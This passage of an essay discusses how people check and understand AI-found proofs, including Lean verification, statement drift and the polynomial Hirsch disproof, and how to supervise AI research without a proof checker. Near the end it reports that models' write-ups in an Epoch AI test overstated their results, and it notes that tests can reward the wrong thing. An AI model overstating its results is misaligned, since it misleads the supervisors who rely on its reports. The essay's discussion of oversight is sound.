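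Finding and formalizing the Unique Games proof took less time, under six weeks from the start of the model's training. OpenAI began that training on August 28, according to its *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. Dor Minzer, a leading expert on the conjecture, heard rumors of a proof on September 11, as Ben Brubaker reports in Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026). The paper is dated September 23, and the Lean version was public by October 7.

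Lean comes close to the ideal evaluator in Christiano's scheme of search and evaluation. It almost never accepts an invalid proof, so a model can make thousands of attempts without filling the results with convincing but invalid proofs. Epoch AI, a research group that tests models on open conjectures stated in Lean, calls this kind of verification definitive, but adds that a solution needn't contain significant new ideas.

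### What people have to check

Lean can't check whether the theorem stated in it is the one people wanted, and Isabelle had the same limitation with the chessboard. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, worries less about bugs in Lean than about people or models translating a theorem into it incorrectly.

Leaving one condition out of a formal statement can make a theorem trivial. The Unique Games theorem, for example, requires a fast procedure for turning a SAT problem into a game. If the formal statement omitted the speed requirement, a slow procedure could solve the SAT problem by trying every possibility, then output a fixed easy game if there is a solution and a fixed impossible one if there isn't. Lean would accept a proof based on this procedure.

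To check for such gaps, a person needs to read the final statement and the definitions of a game, a SAT problem and a fast procedure, but not the hundreds of files that lead to the statement. For some results there is almost nothing to read. The release includes a proof that five colors aren't enough to color the plane so that any two points exactly one unit apart have different colors. The formal proof has about 24,500 lines, but the statement is only that no such coloring exists.

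Even so, this task takes longer to organize than the machine's. On October 10, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements in the release matched the original problems. Xie's survey, which describes the release as of October 11, lists the Lean version of the Unique Games proof as covering the full conjecture, including the time limit and the freedom to choose the two percentages independently. The check relied partly on AI readers. Lu and colleagues considered the risk of a mismatch serious enough to name it "statement drift" and design their system around it.

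A valid Lean proof also doesn't guarantee that the accompanying paper is right. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) makes this point about OpenAI's earlier proof on the behavior of fluids. The translation into Lean may repair or replace steps of the written argument. The Lean proof would still establish the theorem, but someone reading the paper to learn why the theorem is true might learn an argument that doesn't work.

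### Understanding why it works

The day after the release, Aaronson wrote that humans had apparently understood almost none of the proofs. Moshkovitz found the Unique Games paper impossible to read without AI help. Among other things, it relied on earlier work without explaining how this could succeed despite known impossibility results.

One such puzzle is why the new theorem doesn't give a fast way to solve SAT problems, since an algorithm from 2010 solves unique games faster than anyone expects to solve SAT. Xie explains that the games in the new proof are too enormous for the algorithm to solve SAT quickly, but the paper never discusses this. To take invented numbers, suppose the algorithm needs 2^(n^0.1) steps for a game of size n. If a SAT problem of size m became a game of size m³, the algorithm would solve it in about 2^(m^0.3) steps, which would astonish experts. If the game had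 size m^20, the algorithm would need about 2^(m²) steps, more than trying every possibility. Lean can check the proof without this explanation, since each step is valid either way, but a mathematician who wants to know what else the method can do probably needs it.

Moshkovitz made some progress by asking OpenAI's model Astra what the new code guarantees for proper encodings and for all others. Astra's answer combined claims from all over the paper. People need statements of such guarantees to divide the reading, so that one person can study why the code provides them while another studies how the rest of the proof uses them.

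Fortnow asked Claude for a clearer version of the whole paper and got one, which led Gasarch to wonder why OpenAI hadn't done the same. Gasarch expected that people would read, understand and, if necessary, fix the proofs, but thought it would take time. Seven weeks after the release, The Economist's *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* (2026) still described many AI-powered proofs as too big for humans to digest.

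Understanding doesn't always take so long. The Komlós conjecture is about a list of arrows, each at most one unit long, in a space of any dimension. According to the conjecture, one can reverse some of the arrows so that no coordinate of their sum exceeds a fixed bound, however many arrows there are. *Proving the Komlós conjecture slowly* (2026) recounts what happened after a first proof appeared. An AI-assisted proof lowered the bound from about 7.5 to 6.9. Mathematicians then found that they could drop many of the advanced techniques if they didn't care about the exact bound. Karingula and Lovett found a more elementary proof, and Bansal described another, explaining how it differs from earlier failed attempts.

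By November 2026, people could choose between several proofs and read an introduction to one. Knowing that the conjecture was true probably helped, because people looking for a simpler proof didn't have to worry that none existed. The Unique Games theorem may not have a short proof like the one for the mutilated chessboard.

### A walk that is too long

A second example comes from optimization. The constraints on a plan can be pictured as enclosing a shape with flat sides, with the best plan at one of its corners. The simplex algorithm looks for that corner by moving from corner to corner along the edges. The polynomial Hirsch conjecture held that a reasonably short path along the edges connects any two corners, even in high dimensions.

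On November 24, 2026, OpenAI released a Lean-checked disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, as Gil Kalai reported in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False...* (November 2026). The disproof means that on some bodies even the shortest walk between certain corners is very long. No rule for choosing the next edge can therefore make the simplex algorithm fast from every starting corner. Anyone looking for such a rule was looking for something that doesn't exist, like the students who looked for four odd numbers that add up to 17.

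The same day, OpenAI released an efficient algorithm for these planning problems whose number of arithmetic steps doesn't depend on how many digits the numbers have. Sophie Huiberts, who studies optimization, wrote in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (November 2026) that the two results settle the big open problems of her field. The new algorithm can't always work by walking along edges. Researchers already had methods in the 1980s that cut through the inside of the body instead. Lean can confirm that no short walk exists, but a person still has to see that this is a reason to stop looking for better walking rules.

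### Whether a solution is the goal

Mathematicians disagree about how much a proof is worth before anyone understands it. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026), Terence Tao and 24 other Fields medalists accepted that AI can now solve major problems. They argued that solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding, and that AI companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as a benchmark.

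According to *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* (Hairer, 2026), OpenAI's response to this statement led to the creation of AGMAI, an independent advisory group of nine people, including Hairer. In *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), AGMAI asked companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that others can't use. It recommended that companies that do so anyway provide readable papers, Lean proofs where possible, and money to help people understand the results, with mathematicians rather than the companies in charge of that work. OpenAI has said it will fund workshops and conferences for this purpose. The Association for Human Mathematics was not persuaded, and in a statement the day after the release it denied that the papers advance the subject at all.

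Xie replies to the medallists that a proof also contains methods, which people can use whatever the company's reasons for producing the proof. Xie's example is a lemma from one of OpenAI's papers on the limits of simple circuits. The paper applied the lemma to circuits with three layers, and Xie reports using it to get a result for any fixed number of layers.

This shows that machine-found proofs can lead to more mathematics. It doesn't fully answer the medallists' objection, because someone can apply a lemma correctly without knowing why it holds, just as the students who learned one matchstick trick could use it without naming it. The objection matters more to a supervisor who has to decide where to use the idea next than to one who only needs to know whether a theorem is true, since a checked proof is enough for that.

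### Research without a proof checker

Even in mathematics, many results have no formal proof. Leech and colleagues counted complete Lean proofs for 42% of the problems in OpenAI's release. By October 10, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for mathematics at this level. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), which presents a model's attempts at ten research problems, acknowledges that such proofs are hard to judge without expert review.

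Most research results can't be formally proved. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI tested whether models could invent an AI training method as good as one that people had recently found. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, neither having been exposed to that method. Both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models that started with knowledge of the method did better but didn't fully solve the task, so having the idea again left a good deal of work to do.

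The test covered only two models and one method to rediscover, so it can't show that models are generally worse at inventing training methods than at proving theorems. But it does show that a supervisor without Lean loses an automatic check for overstatement. Lean returns an error message when a model overstates a proof, while a report that overstates an experiment looks much like an honest one.

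The closest substitute for a proof checker is to run the experiment again. Like a second evaluator, a second run helps if its errors are independent of the first run's, as chance errors are. But if the test rewards something other than what the supervisor wants, a useless method can pass every time, and more runs only add confidence in the wrong result. Each run also costs money, whereas anyone with the files can recheck a Lean proof cheaply.

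Epoch AI also knew how much improvement was possible, because people had already found a better method, so it could see that 15% was a poor result. A supervisor will often lack this knowledge. On a new question, a small gain might be the best anyone can do, or it might mean that the model never found the right approach. A supervisor could ask a second model to criticize the work, as in debate, or have several teams start from different descriptions of the problem. Neither method would settle the matter, but a large gap between the teams' results would show that the weaker teams had missed something.

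In experimental fields, understanding why a result holds also helps people predict whether it will hold in new cases. Lean makes this unnecessary in mathematics. The Unique Games theorem covers every unique game, even if no one ever understands the proof. But a training method that works on ten small models may not work on one a thousand times larger. To predict whether it will, a supervisor needs either a very expensive test or a good idea of why it worked on the small ones.
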